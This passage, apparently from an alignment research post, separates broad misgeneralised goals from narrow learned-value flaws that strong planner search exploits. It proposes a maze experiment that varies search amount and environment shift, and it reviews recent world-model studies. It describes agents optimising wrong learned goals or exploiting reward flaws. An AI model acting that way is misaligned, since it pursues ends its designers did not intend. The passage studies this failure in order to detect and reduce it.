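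I think the snow detector gives the best answer for learned values. A broad flaw, such as "snow means wolf" or "the end of the level is good", shows up as soon as the surroundings change. A narrow flaw, like the thin spike in the theorems about small errors, would rarely show up in ordinary use, and a strong search is the most likely way to reach it. Both are errors in the same learned function, but tests that find the broad ones may miss the narrow ones. Diamond dust under a hand-written rule is a separate failure, because better learning would not prevent it.

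### An experiment that would separate them

Whether this picture is right is partly an empirical question. An experiment could vary the environment and the search separately:

1. Train an agent with a world model, a learned value model and a planner on mazes in which the cheese is nearly always in the corner.
2. Keep the planner's search fixed at, say, ten plans, and test the agent on mazes in which the cheese is elsewhere 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the time.
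3. Keep the mazes like those in training and let the planner compare ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand plans.
4. Run every combination of the two.
5. Repeat everything with the game's real rules in place of the world model, and again with the written reward in place of the learned value model.

The task would need to allow extreme solutions, which a single piece of cheese doesn't. A game in which the mouse could collect, stack or crumble several pieces might be enough. The repeats in the last step would show whether a failure came from the world model, the learned values or the written reward.

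If broad and narrow flaws differ as suggested above, moving the cheese should cause a large loss even when the planner considers only ten plans, while a longer search in familiar mazes should cause little loss at first and more later. Adding a few per cent of varied mazes to the training should then remove most of the loss from moving the cheese but leave much of the loss from longer search. If there is only one failure, the same extra data should reduce both losses by about the same proportion. Longer search might also do far more damage in unfamiliar mazes than in familiar ones, which would be the most worrying outcome for planners meant to work in the real world.

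No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied both the search and the environment, though several have varied one of them. Tian and colleagues lengthened the search and left the environment alone. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that success in planning drops sharply for most world models after mild changes to properties such as colour, shape and size. In its tests, the world model's average prediction error barely distinguished successful plans from failed ones. This is consistent with the inequality, because the loss depends on errors about the chosen plan and the best plan, which an average over the whole prediction can hide. *AdaJEPA* (2026) tested planners on unseen shapes, altered physics and five maze layouts not among the 25 used in training.

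*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) comes closest to a combined design. It compares ways of updating a world model while the agent uses it. The experiments cover seven kinds of image corruption and changes in the colour, shape, mass and damping of objects, and they use both planners that sample plans at random and planners that improve a plan step by step. The usual procedure stays the same throughout, with the sampling planner planning five actions, carrying out one and planning again, up to 30 times. The paper therefore compares two kinds of planner without testing the effect of giving one planner more time.

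Testing these systems on every combination of environment and amount of search would still not answer the question about values. Like the planners on Wall, they work towards a goal that the experimenter supplies, so they have no learned value model that could have picked up the wrong goal. The agents trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and by Brown and Young did learn their goals from rewards, but they had no planner, so no one could test them with longer searches.
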